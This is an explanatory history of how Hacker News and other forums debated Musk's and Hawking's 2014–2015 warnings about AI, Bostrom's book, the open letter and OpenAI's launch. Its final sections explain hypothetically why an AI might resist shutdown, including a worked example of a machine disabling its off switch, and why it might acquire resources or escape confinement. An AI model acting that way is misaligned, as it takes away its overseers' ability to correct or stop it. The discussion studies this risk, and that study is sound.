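# How Hacker News received Musk's and Hawking's warnings about AI, 2014 to 2015

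## What did Musk and Hawking say, and where on Hacker News was it discussed?

In the second half of 2014, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking each warned publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity. In January 2015, a group of AI researchers followed with an open letter asking for research into making AI safe and beneficial. The warnings reached Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion forum whose readers are mainly programmers and startup founders. Before Musk or Hawking spoke, commenters there were arguing over how close AI was to human ability and who was competent to judge.

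Musk and Hawking were worried about general AI and superintelligence, neither of which existed. All the AI in use in 2014 was narrow AI, built for one kind of task, such as recognising speech. General AI would be able to do most of the intellectual work that people can. Many people at the time called it "strong AI" or "full AI", and Hacker News commenters also wrote "hard AI" or "AGI". A superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly every field. One hypothetical route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design faster and faster because each improvement makes it a better designer. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects.

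### The tweets of August 2014

*Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) quotes two tweets that Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, posted on 3 August 2014. In the first, he recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and wrote, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In the second, he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," and added that this was "increasingly probable".

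A boot loader is the small program that runs first when a computer starts. It loads the operating system, hands over control and then has nothing more to do. Musk's metaphor casts humanity as the boot loader, a joke programmers understood without explanation.

Musk qualified the nuclear comparison with "potentially" and gave no date or mechanism. Readers had to go to the book for those, but few Americans could yet do so. East Idaho News, in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014), gave its American release date as 1 September. On 4 August, The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* reported that the tweet had received thousands of retweets and favorites. Pasick's headline had changed "AI" to "robots", though neither tweet mentions robots.

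### What *Superintelligence* argues

Bostrom's argument starts with gorillas. HN Books' *Hacker News Comments on Superintelligence* reprints the publisher's summary of his book above a collection of forum comments. According to the summary, humans dominate the planet because of a few abilities that other animals' brains lack, so the fate of the gorillas now depends more on us than on them. A machine that surpassed human brains in general intelligence could put us in the gorillas' place. If it could also redesign itself, this might happen quickly, through an intelligence explosion, and leave little time to correct mistakes.

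A machine doesn't have to be hostile to be dangerous. Bostrom treats intelligence and goals as separate, so a very capable system might pursue almost any aim, including a trivial one. Some intermediate steps help with any aim. According to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), a sufficiently capable system will prefer to go on existing and to acquire physical and computing resources, because both help it finish its assigned task. People are then in its way, or are made of material it can use. A commenter in the HN Books collection pointed out that a programmer can name a function be_nice_to_people(), but the name has no effect on what the function does, and being nice to people is extremely hard to specify in detail.

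Humans have the advantage of making the first move, so the book asks whether people could set up the initial conditions of a "seed" AI so that humanity would survive the explosion. Bostrom gave no firm date. The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) summarised his view as being that there is some likelihood of superintelligence this century, and that many of the possible scenarios end in humanity's destruction. The World Economic Forum piece, whose author worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was not a sceptic, conceded that the argument about self-preservation and resources does not by itself establish a serious existential threat. The technical problems might look less daunting after some decades of research, or governments might cooperate as they did over the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

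### Musk at MIT, 24 October 2014

Musk made his best-known remark in an unprepared answer at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department. Someone in the audience asked whether he had plans to enter the field of AI, and whether the technology was anywhere near ready. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, Musk addressed neither point. He said that people should be very careful with AI and that, if he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", it was probably that. He was also inclined to think that AI needed "some regulatory oversight", perhaps both national and international, to keep people from doing something very foolish.

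He then said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He described the man in the stories who has the pentagram and the holy water and is sure he can control the demon, but it doesn't work out. The story is about misplaced confidence in a method of control, which is close to Bostrom's worry. When only the word "demon" is quoted, the remark sounds like a claim that machines are evil. When the questioner joked that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would not be going to Mars, Musk replied that HAL would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison.

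The headlines featured Musk's demon remark, not his call for regulation. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) did not mention his call for an international regulatory framework until its next-to-last sentence. An *Independent* article that the Oxford Martin School reposted as *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* left it out. That article also opened by quoting Musk as calling AI the "biggest existential threat there is", which dropped his "probably" and turned a guess into a flat statement. The neglect of his regulatory proposal was a loss for programmers, because they can debate oversight of AI research on its merits, while talk of a demon mostly invites jokes.

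Musk was involved in AI himself. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk*, he had joined Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg and actor Ashton Kutcher in a $40 million investment in Vicarious, a company that planned to build an artificial brain able to think like a person. In June he had told CNBC that he wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on". He had also joined the advisory board of CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which published the MIT answer with the sentence on oversight intact.

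### Hawking and the BBC, 2 December 2014

In the spring of 2014, an article under Hawking's name had already warned that dismissing advanced AI could be the "worst mistake in history". It also called AI "potentially the best or worst thing to happen to humanity in history". The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, quoted from the article with approval.

The BBC interview began with a question about the computer system Hawking used to speak, because he had motor neurone disease. Intel had just built him a new one, and engineers from the British company SwiftKey had contributed software that learned how he wrote and suggested the next word. As the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported, the upgrade involved a basic form of AI. Hawking said that the primitive forms of AI so far had already proved very useful, but he feared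 something that could match or surpass humans. Developing "full artificial intelligence", he warned, "could spell the end of the human race." He described what is known as an intelligence explosion, saying that such a machine would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" and that humans, with their slow biological evolution, could not compete.

Hawking's warning was about "full" artificial intelligence, but the BBC's headline dropped that word. A reader who saw only the headline could think that he was condemning the technology he was using to speak. News Sniffer's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, a record of changes to the article, shows the same headline on two versions about four hours apart. LessWrong is a separate forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. A post there the same day, *[LINK] Steven Hawking warns of the dangers of AI*, noted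 that the story was then the most read and most shared on the BBC's news site.

For balance, the BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who believed that people would remain in charge of AI "for a decently long time". But Carpenter also expected full AI within the next few decades. He was betting on a good outcome, but said that nobody could know whether a machine more intelligent than us would help us, ignore us or conceivably destroy us. His view of the facts was closer to Hawking's than the BBC's contrast between gloom and optimism suggests.

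### How Hacker News works

Y Combinator, an investor in young technology companies, runs Hacker News. Any registered user can submit a link, which first appears on a page of new submissions. Other users vote for it, and a link that collects votes quickly climbs to the front page, where most readers look. The ranking formula divides a submission's points by a power of its age, so even a popular link sinks within a day or so. Flags from users, decisions by moderators and software that demotes heated discussions can push it down sooner. A submission and its comments are called a thread.

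People on Hacker News upvote an article because they agree with it, want to see others criticize it, or plan to read it later, and the point total does not separate these motives. Several hundred points on a link about Musk would therefore show that many readers were interested in it, but not that they shared his fear.

Comments have scores too, but since 2011 Y Combinator has shown a comment's score only to the person who wrote it. The copy of a comment by TorKlingberg (2015), for example, has a name and a date above the text but no score. Slashdot, an older technology forum, does show scores. In Slashdot's *Elon Musk Warns Against Unleashing Artificial Intelligence "Demon"* (2014), a comment comparing Musk's fear to Mickey Mouse losing control of the brooms is labeled "Score:4, Funny". Hacker News readers can go only by the order of the comments, which depends on age as well as votes, and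 a reply appears beneath the comment it answers whatever its score. A comment at the top of a thread has probably pleased more people than one at the bottom, but nobody outside the company can tell how many more.

### The threads

Searches of mirror sites that keep copies of old Hacker News pages did not find the threads on the tweets, the MIT answer, the BBC interview or the open letter. The HN Books collection includes Hacker News comments that recommend *Superintelligence*, but two of them, from January 2016 and July 2017, are too late to count as first reactions.

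Three complete threads from the surrounding months deal with the same dispute about what machines can do. thewarrior's *David Deutsch On Artificial Intelligence* (2013), about an essay on AI by another physicist, was posted almost a year before the BBC interview. mgunes's *The Stupidity of Computers* (2014) came six months before the tweets. jonbaer's *'Soft' Artificial Intelligence Is Suddenly Everywhere* (2015) appeared six days after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, announced the open letter. Slashdot threads survive on two of the events themselves, the MIT answer and the open letter. hypnosec started the thread on the letter, *AI Experts Sign Open Letter Pledging To Protect Mankind From Machines*. Slashdot had different readers, so their comments are not evidence of opinion on Hacker News.

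| Forum and submission | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News: thewarrior, "David Deutsch On Artificial Intelligence" | 13 December 2013 | 100 | 59 |
| Hacker News: mgunes, "The Stupidity of Computers" | 7 February 2014 | 181 | 94 |
| Hacker News: jonbaer, "'Soft' Artificial Intelligence Is Suddenly Everywhere" | 17 January 2015 | 124 | 56 |
| Slashdot: "Elon Musk Warns Against Unleashing Artificial Intelligence 'Demon'" | 27 October 2014 | none | 583 |
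| Slashdot: hypnosec, "AI Experts Sign Open Letter Pledging To Protect Mankind From Machines" | 12 January 2015 | none | 258 |

Counting the commenters on each side of these threads would not reliably show what Hacker News readers thought. The 56 comments under the "soft AI" article came from at most 56 people, all of whom chose to write, on a forum with far more silent readers. Someone who agrees with a comment can just vote for it, while someone who disagrees has a reason to reply, so the visible text leans towards dispute. Threads also drift off topic. The article was about the commercial spread of narrow AI, but within a few replies one commenter was working through a proof about a loop that fills a five-element array with the number 42. Others were arguing over whether drones would be used to rescue people or shoot them.

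Musk's popularity on Hacker News may also have skewed the discussion. In a May 2015 thread about Tesla's new energy business, TorKlingberg, a self-described Tesla fan, complained that "only enthusiastic comments are allowed in certain threads on HN". This is one user's complaint, and it wasn't about AI. But if Musk's admirers did vote down criticism of his companies, they may also have voted down criticism of his AI warnings, and someone reading the threads later can't correct for that.

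## Did it matter that Musk and Hawking were not AI researchers?

Skeptics on Hacker News doubted that Musk and Hawking were competent to issue warnings about AI. Musk ran companies that made cars and rockets, Hawking was a theoretical physicist, and neither did research on AI. Skeptics also said that journalists repeated the warnings because the names were famous, and that the fear came from religion or films. If TorKlingberg was right that some threads tolerated only enthusiasm for Tesla, general dislike of Musk is an unlikely source of the doubts, though one complaint is weak evidence.

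### The complaint about physicists

Hacker News commenters were already accusing physicists of overreach a year before Hawking spoke to the BBC. In December 2013, the user thewarrior submitted an essay by the physicist David Deutsch, who argued that research on general AI had made no progress in six decades and needed a breakthrough in philosophy. The first commenter, also a physicist, called Deutsch a victim of "what being good at theoretical physics tends to do to one's mind". Someone with a physics degree quoted the investor Peter Thiel, who said that physics PhDs think they know all things because they know fundamental things. Another user thought physicists in finance had too much faith in their mathematical skills.

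A second physicist objected that the opening comment was a rant with "no specific rebuttal of the article". The first commenter responded by disputing Deutsch's claim that mainstream psychology had abandoned behaviorism, which explains people by what they do and leaves out what they think. According to the commenter, only the word had gone out of use, and much of the theory survived in cognitive psychology. Complaints about expertise are most useful when, like this one, they identify a specific mistake that other people can check.

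The commenter also said that anyone with serious opinions on a subject "better have in depth knowledge of the subject matter". That would have ruled out Hawking on AI, and a good part of the thread as well. One user rejected Deutsch's account of thinking and suggested that creativity is mostly finding good approximate solutions to hard problems, and a reply called this "equally unfounded".

Deutsch and Hawking also disagreed with each other. Deutsch thought progress toward general AI had stalled, and the commenter who called him arrogant complained that Deutsch made the subject look harder than it probably was. Hawking feared that general AI would arrive and then redesign itself. A critic could call either physicist arrogant, so the charge doesn't show which of them was right.

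Deutsch's defender made a more interesting point, using a distinction from an essay by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Dyson sorts thinkers into birds, who survey the landscape from above, and frogs, who study the details close up. The defender said Deutsch was approaching AI as a bird, while typical AI researchers were frogs. Whether people could control a machine more capable than themselves is a question for birds. The 2015 open letter acknowledged that AI research had so far focused largely on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose", so an outsider who raised the question was raising one that researchers had not yet studied much.

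### Whose argument was it?

Some Hacker News commenters knew that the case for worrying about AI didn't originate with Musk and Hawking. On 8 May 2015, in a comment collected by Hacker News Books, a site that gathers the forum's comments on books, a user called arkx traced a "new wave of fear of strong AI" to Bostrom's writings and added that Musk had "helped to spread the word". In June a user called johnconner told someone with similar fears that others had been giving warnings for some time, and recommended Bostrom's book.

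If Musk was passing on Bostrom's argument about goals and resources, how little he knew about AI has no bearing on whether that argument is sound. A determined skeptic could still raise the same objection against Bostrom, who was a philosopher. It was harder to raise against Stuart Russell, who wrote the spring 2014 article with Hawking, because Russell was a computer science professor at Berkeley and had co-written the standard AI textbook.

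Many specialists shared Hawking's starting assumption. The World Economic Forum piece referred to a survey of the world's most-cited living AI scientists, who strongly expected that AI would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person at some point this century, though they thought it very difficult to say when. A skeptic who deferred to the experts therefore had to accept that general AI was probably coming and could dispute only its consequences.

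Expertise matters more when a speaker gives no argument. Hawking described a mechanism in a sentence or two, but Musk's tweets and his MIT answer contained almost none, so listeners had to rely on his judgment and could fairly ask what it was based on. His defenders could point to his investments. *Worries Musk* reported that he was an early investor in Vicarious and in DeepMind, an AI company that Google later bought. It is unclear how much he learned from investing. On LessWrong, a commenter in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety* wasn't sure how investing would help anyone monitor AI, unless the companies gave their investors information they withheld from others. Another LessWrong thread, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, discussed a comment by Musk that had since disappeared from the web. One participant wrote that nothing from DeepMind would "escape onto the internet" any time soon, because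 the company's work was narrow AI.

An investor may see a demonstration before the public does, but seeing it early doesn't teach him how to judge it. Musk's stakes in the two companies show little more than that he took the subject seriously.

### Celebrity, religion and film

The complaint about celebrity was really about journalists. Ten days after the BBC interview, *The Future Threat of AI* (2014), a post on the blog NeuroLogica, observed that Hawking's and Musk's names attract attention and predicted that the issue would distract the media for a day or two. That reasonably describes how news works, but it has no bearing on whether Hawking was right. Fame was also useful. A participant in *Musk on AGI Timeframes* noted that Musk reached a somewhat different audience from the usual one for talk of AI risk.

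The most developed version of the comparison with religion came from Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its face recognition. In *The Myth Of AI*, a talk published in November, Lanier (2014) responded to news reports of earlier comments by Musk and Hawking. He said that he respected both men tremendously, but he objected to the idea of AI, which he called "a fake thing". He argued that people had taken useful techniques, such as classifying patterns, and added a story in which engineers create a new form of life that surpasses its makers. In his view, both those who welcome a takeover by machines and those who dread it believe this story.

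Lanier thought the story did practical harm. Researchers promise too much, disappoint their backers and lose their funding, a cycle known in the field as an AI winter. Users defer to recommendations that nobody has compared with an alternative. Lanier said Netflix's suggestions distract viewers from how few films the service has to stream. His main example was automatic translation, which works by matching new text against a vast stock of human translations. Because slang and current events change, companies have to gather new examples every day from millions of translators, whom they don't pay. Calling the result an intelligent machine hides those people. Lanier compared this to telling laborers that their pyramid is for a god when it is for the elite.

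Lanier's argument about who gets paid is strong and didn't depend on any forecast, but it doesn't answer Bostrom. A system assembled from other people's unpaid work could still be very capable and pursue a badly chosen goal. Resembling an old story doesn't make a prediction false either, just as the existence of flood myths doesn't mean that rivers won't flood. Lanier's claim that AI did not exist would answer Bostrom if it meant that nothing like general AI could be built, but he argued mainly that the label misdescribed the software of 2014.

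Musk prompted some of the talk about films by bringing up movies himself on CNBC in June 2014. A commenter in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety* took his reference to *The Terminator* as a sign that he was imagining an revolt of evil robots and hadn't grasped the actual risk. Bostrom (2015) complained in *A Difficult Topic* that "for some bizarre reason" many people feel it is important to talk about science fiction when the future of machine intelligence comes up, and that people tend to fit any complex new idea to a familiar cliché.

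### What AI researchers told Popular Science

Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) reported the views of people who, unlike Musk and Hawking, were AI researchers. Its writer had interviewed them for a planned print story. In early 2015 Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, answered a question about superintelligence on Reddit and joined what the magazine called "the A.I. panic of 2015", and the writer decided to publish the researchers' answers right away. He had approached Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Yann LeCun of Facebook, two pioneers of deep learning, and the founders of Vicarious. He said that he had chosen them for their research history, not for any opinions they had already published.

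None of them expected superintelligence to appear suddenly. According to one answer, which the magazine displayed in large type, researchers would be "baffled" to build a machine with the intelligence of a mouse in the near future. The writer concluded from an answer by Scott Phoenix, a co-founder of Vicarious, that the company spent no time or money on guarding against superintelligence. This was awkward for Musk, who had invested in the company and had written that the leading AI companies had "taken great steps to ensure safety".

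The replies were milder than the headline. LeCun said that Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons was "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". Bengio, by the magazine's account, spoke about the present "without slamming the door on the future unknown". The writer summed up their shared view as one about timing, in that the researchers were not worried about superintelligence catching them by surprise. That was a good reason not to panic in 2015, but it left open what people should do if superintelligent machines do arrive. On that question, Bengio and LeCun had already signed, or would soon sign, the same document as Musk and Hawking.

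### The open letter

The open letter was the best available test of the objection because it showed what researchers would say under their own names. It came out of a three-day conference on AI safety that began on 2 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute invited about 70 researchers and no reporters, so that people could speak candidly. The participants also contributed to a longer document on research priorities, which the institute attached to the letter. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, worked on both documents, and the physicist Max Tegmark was the contact for questions.

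The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is short and mild. It reports a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily, says that the eradication of disease and poverty is "not unfathomable", and recommends more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It doesn't propose a pause or regulation, and it never mentions extinction or superintelligence. Its closest approach to a warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls". It also mentions a panel on long-term AI futures that AAAI, the field's main professional association, convened in 2008 and 2009, years before Musk's tweets.

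Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the letter for the institute on 11 January 2015, although the institute's page now gives 28 October 2015 as the publication date. On the day of the announcement, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 signatories, including Russell, all three founders of DeepMind, both founders of Vicarious and the president of AAAI. Musk and Hawking also signed. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures by the time *AI Magazine* reprinted it later in 2015 as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the institute's counter now shows 11,251. The early names are better evidence of expert opinion than the later totals, because the full list also includes venture investors, a geneticist and a co-founder of Skype.

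After the letter, nobody could fairly say that only outsiders wanted research on AI safety. But it did not show that researchers shared Hawking's fear, and Selman, one of its contributors, said that they mostly didn't. *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (Popular Science, 2015) quotes him as saying that a takeover by superintelligent machines was "not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned that a mortgage company's software might break privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data, or that a system given a broad goal might reach it in a way nobody had anticipated. He thought "a few people" should work on superintelligence, and that they might start by working out whether the problem was real.

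Selman also argued for deferring to people who had worked on AI for 20 or 30 years, who he said understood complexity and scaling a little better than newcomers did. They knew that a computer may be unable to solve in practice a problem it can solve in principle, because the difficulty can grow exponentially while resources don't. He was unsure whether computers would ever be great programmers or mathematicians, and thought the barriers might be fundamental. His argument deserves more respect than a joke about physicists, since he gives a reason that others can examine. But Russell also had decades in the field and was more worried, so seniority alone could not settle the matter.

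Reporters turned the letter into a doom warning anyway. In the headline that hypnosec submitted to Slashdot, the experts pledged to protect mankind from machines, but the letter contains no such pledge. Popular Science accused CNET and the BBC of writing their stories without interviewing anyone who had worked on the letter, and padding them with old quotations from Musk and Hawking. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, was alarmed that the coverage dealt almost exclusively with superintelligence. The magazine's writer then overcorrected by playing down superintelligence, which had its own section in the attached research document. Popular Science admitted in an update that the article had "underplayed" the institute's interest in acting on it.

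It is hard to say how Hacker News took the letter without the thread. The closest evidence is the thread that jonbaer started about a *Wall Street Journal* article on narrow AI. One commenter asked where the newspaper had been for the last 30 years, given that such systems had been commercially successful since the 1980s. The comment shows the same impatience with reporters, but it isn't about the letter. Slashdot's readers mostly seem to have enjoyed themselves. When the *Popular Science* writer posted his article there, in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI* (2015), the first reply accused him of being one of the machines, and the next borrowed HAL 9000's line "I can't do that."

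### Musk's $10 million

On 15 January, four days after the letter appeared, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. In Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he explained the gift by pointing to the signatories, with whom he said he agreed: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk was now using the argument from authority himself, but the researchers supported him slightly less than he implied, because many of them didn't share his view of how bad things could get.

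People anywhere in the world could apply for the money. CSER (2015) reported that most of it would go to technical research on AI and the rest to related work in economics, law, ethics and policy. Applicants who passed a first round had until 17 May to submit a full proposal, and the institute planned to announce the awards around 1 July and start paying in September. The grants let people with relevant credentials choose the research methods, whatever one thought of Musk's own. Some news sites still wrote about killer machines. Jalopnik's headline was *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You*, and Engadget wrote on its *Future of Life Institute* page that the money would keep AI "from going full Skynet", a reference to the computer network in the *Terminator* films.

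### Altman and the launch of OpenAI

In 2015, Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator, the firm that runs Hacker News. He wasn't an AI researcher either, although he had been a student in Stanford's AI lab. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he recalled learning there that programs often achieve their goals "in unpredicted ways", and warned that survival would be a useful subgoal for many programs. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he argued for regulation. He thought that superhuman machine intelligence was probably decades away, and that many people dismissed the threat because they were almost proud of believing that no machine could replicate their minds.

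A third post, Altman's *Technology predictions*, challenged the experts directly by listing confident forecasts that had failed, several of them by leading authorities. Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine" in 1933. Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. The last entry, credited to "many otherwise smart people" in 2015, was that superhuman machine intelligence is "prima facie ridiculous". The list shows that experts can be badly wrong about their own subject, but not how often, because it leaves out the dismissals that turned out to be correct. To his credit, Altman included a failed prediction by enthusiasts, that Bitcoin would trade at $10,000 by the end of 2014.

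On 11 December 2015, Altman and Musk announced OpenAI, a new research organization, which they co-chaired. Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced* (2015) reprinted the announcement, which said the backers had committed $1 billion and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The backers included YC Research, Y Combinator's research arm. Bengio, whom *Popular Science* had quoted arguing against the panic, was an adviser.

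Hacker News readers were very interested in OpenAI's announcement. *HN Time Capsule* (Karpathy, 2015) preserves that day's front page, on which "Introducing OpenAI" has 1,107 points and 376 comments. An interview headlined "How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers from Taking Over" came second with 344 points and 171 comments. The announcement's lead in comments was much narrower, as a thread in which an immigration lawyer answered questions drew 310 comments. Points measure interest, not agreement, and some of the interest may have come from OpenAI's ties to Y Combinator, which owns the forum.

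### Who gives the warning now

In 2026, the warning can't be dismissed as coming only from a physicist and a car maker, because prominent AI researchers share the concern. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who signed the 2015 letter, left Google in 2023 and has since warned that AI could slip out of human control. Paul Christiano, who signed as a graduate student at Berkeley and later helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, also takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously.

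Other researchers still disagree. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will take decades to unfold because people and organizations adopt new technology slowly. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, acting on its own and potentially superintelligent.

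## Was AI too primitive in 2014 for the warnings to matter?

The merit of most technical objections on Hacker News doesn't depend on who raises them, and some of the objections date from the days of the warnings. HackerNews Readings, a website that collects the forum's book recommendations, preserves comments from 2 December 2014, when the BBC published Hawking's interview, and from 15 January 2015, the day of Musk's gift. It keeps only comments that name a book, in this case *Superintelligence*, so it includes more comments from Bostrom's readers than from his critics.

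On the day of the gift, a user called ggreer wrote that others in the thread were claiming that superhuman AI was impossible, that any AI smarter than people would also be more moral, and that its makers could keep it in a simulation cut off from the outside world. According to ggreer, they were so sure of this that they thought $10 million for AI safety was a waste. ggreer disagreed with them, so the list may not be fair, but skeptics made similar objections elsewhere in their own words. Many of these are in the HN Books collection, which omits most names and dates. The order of its comments suggests that those below come from the first seven months of 2015, except where another date appears.

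### Narrow systems and the missing path

In jonbaer's thread, one commenter complained that "no serious research is being put into hard AI", and that this had been true for twenty years. The commenter had grown up reading old computer books in which general AI always seemed imminent.

Another commenter suspected that there was no general method to discover. On this view, human thinking is a collection of special-purpose tricks that evolved over millions of years, and it looks general only from the inside. A computer can't work out from physics what a cup is, because a cup is whatever people call a cup. The best reply was that people learn the word by seeing many things that others call cups and extrapolating, which neural networks could already do for some problems. But someone pointed out that "a useless activity" is much harder to recognize than a cup, so the reply didn't settle the matter.

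The most perceptive comment in the thread was about neural networks, which researchers had used since the 1960s and most had given up on by the 1980s. The commenter found it amazing that they now worked, although they had barely changed except in size, and added that "we don't really understand what they're doing when they do work". If size could make a failed technique useful, the weakness of the systems of 2014 was poor evidence about what larger ones would do.

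A year earlier, commenters in mgunes's thread had laughed at NELL, a program that gathered facts from the internet with 87% accuracy. NELL had classed internet cookies as baked goods, and from sentences about deleting cookies and deleting files, it inferred that computer files were baked goods too. One commenter thought computers could never fully understand human language, because so much depends on facial expression, shared experience and double meanings. Someone else had already criticized the submitted article for this kind of reasoning, because its author seemed to think computers would never do the things they couldn't do yet.

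AndrewKemendo made a stronger objection on 4 March 2015, writing that nobody had a path to general AI, not even the people trying to build it, and that talk of its dangers was therefore "wild speculation". In the HN Books collection, a commenter compared planning for it to writing traffic rules for flying cars. The best reply came from someone who pointed out that nobody worried about email's protocol letting people send millions of messages at almost no cost until it was too late to fix, and that engineers have been filtering spam ever since. Waiting for certainty can clearly make a problem harder to fix, but the designers of email had a protocol to examine, while in 2015 nobody had a design for general AI.

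### Would self-improvement speed up or run out?

The Conversation quoted Hawking as saying that AI "would take off on its own". A skeptic in the HN Books collection replied that the frightening scenarios assumed a machine with infinite computing capacity. Another user thought that self-improvement would probably be slow enough for people to deal with. In December 2015, AJ007, who admired Bostrom's book, listed some physical limits on any AI, including the speed of light, energy consumption and the supply of materials for computers. A machine that ran into such limits would gain less and less from each round of redesign, though none of these users mentioned diminishing returns.

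The best reply, again from ggreer, was that the human brain "isn't magic". Human intelligence exists, so machines can presumably reach it, and there is no reason to think evolution stopped at the maximum. Another commenter imagined a genius like the mathematician John von Neumann inventing tools that let the next von Neumann arrive sooner and go further. Software could also copy itself. These replies show that there may be a lot of room above human ability, but not that each step upward makes the next one easier, which is the main point in dispute.

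Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI's first redesign of itself adds 10 units of ability. In one case, each later gain is half the one before. In the other, each is 1.2 times the one before.

| Round | Gain if each is half the last | Total | Gain if each is 1.2 times the last | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 12 | 22 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 14.4 | 36.4 |
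| 10 | 0.02 | 19.98 | 52 | 260 |

The halving gains never add up to more than 20, however many rounds there are, while the total of the growing gains has no limit. The outcome depends on whether the ratio of each gain to the previous one stays below or above 1, so a modest change in that ratio separates a machine that levels off from an intelligence explosion.

The ratio alone doesn't determine how dangerous the machine is. If 20 units is enough to outwit everyone, the machine that levels off is dangerous too, and if each round takes ten years, people have time to react even to growing gains. To find out which case holds, researchers would have to keep the chips, money and staff constant, let AI systems do the research, and measure both the size of successive gains and the time between them. Ordinary progress in AI doesn't show which case holds, because companies keep buying more chips and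 hiring more people.

### Would a program want anything?

On 19 April 2015, the user chubot, who had read *Superintelligence* because Musk tweeted about it, predicted a future of benign "plant-like" intelligences. They would take in enormous amounts of information and produce ingenious answers that no person could have thought of, but this would give them no motive to take over the world. In the HN Books collection, someone responded to talk of AI systems that "want" things by asking, "why would they?"

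The person who had used the word conceded that an AI probably wouldn't feel the emotion of wanting. But they argued that people have to give a machine some objective if they want it to act on its own, and that it might behave as if it had a goal even if they didn't give it one. Their example was a giant calculator with permission to rent its own servers. It might discover that using the servers in a certain way earns money to rent more, and keep doing it.

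Bostrom's best-known example, the AI that turns the Earth into paper clips, annoyed a lot of people. On 30 September 2014, mariusz79 objected that an AI smart enough to do it would know what paper clips are for and see that killing the people who use them makes no sense. This confuses knowing what people want with having a reason to do it. A later skeptic made the better suggestion of telling the machine to make no more than 100 million paper clips "and to rest on Sundays". Someone replied that a machine trying to be as certain as possible of reaching 100 million would still have a reason to remove anyone who might interfere.

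The skeptic also said that nobody in their right mind would build a machine with only one objective, and that the interesting problem was how to balance many. That is a good criticism of the paper clip story as a forecast, but the story's defender used it only to show that a harmless-sounding goal puts no limit on the harm. More goals help only if they include the things people would mind losing, and whoever writes the list may leave some of them out.

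### Why a machine might resist a shutdown

One commenter in the HN Books collection was confident that if an AI began to get out of control, there would be clear signs and plenty of time to "pull the plug". Another commenter replied that software doesn't have to take over the world to be destructive, because a bad program in an important job is enough, and that engineers should therefore build AI so that a small mistake in its instructions causes only a small deviation in its behavior. The reply was sensible but only partly addressed whether people would have time to shut an AI down.

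Bostrom's own reply deals with the plug. A user summarized it in January 2015 after hearing him on a philosophy podcast. It works for almost any goal, and it doesn't require the machine to fear death:

1. The machine compares possible plans by predicting how well each would achieve its goal.
2. It predicts that after a shutdown it will do nothing more for that goal.
3. For most goals, it therefore predicts a worse result if someone shuts it down before it has finished.
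4. A plan that makes a shutdown less likely then scores higher, unless the plan costs more than it saves.

Suppose a machine's only goal is to deliver 100 parcels, and there is a 10% chance that its operator will shut it down before it starts. If it leaves the off switch alone, it will deliver 90 parcels on average. If it first disables the switch, which takes as long as delivering one parcel, it will deliver 99. The machine will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

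The argument fails if the machine doesn't plan ahead, doesn't know about the switch or can't reach it. No AI in 2014 could do all three in the real world, so the commenter was right about the systems of the time. The argument also fails if the designers manage to make accepting a shutdown part of the machine's goal. In the LessWrong discussion *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, one participant insisted that it was easy to program an agent that never wants to leave its box. Another asked how sure anyone could be that the agent still wouldn't want to leave after modifying itself twenty times.

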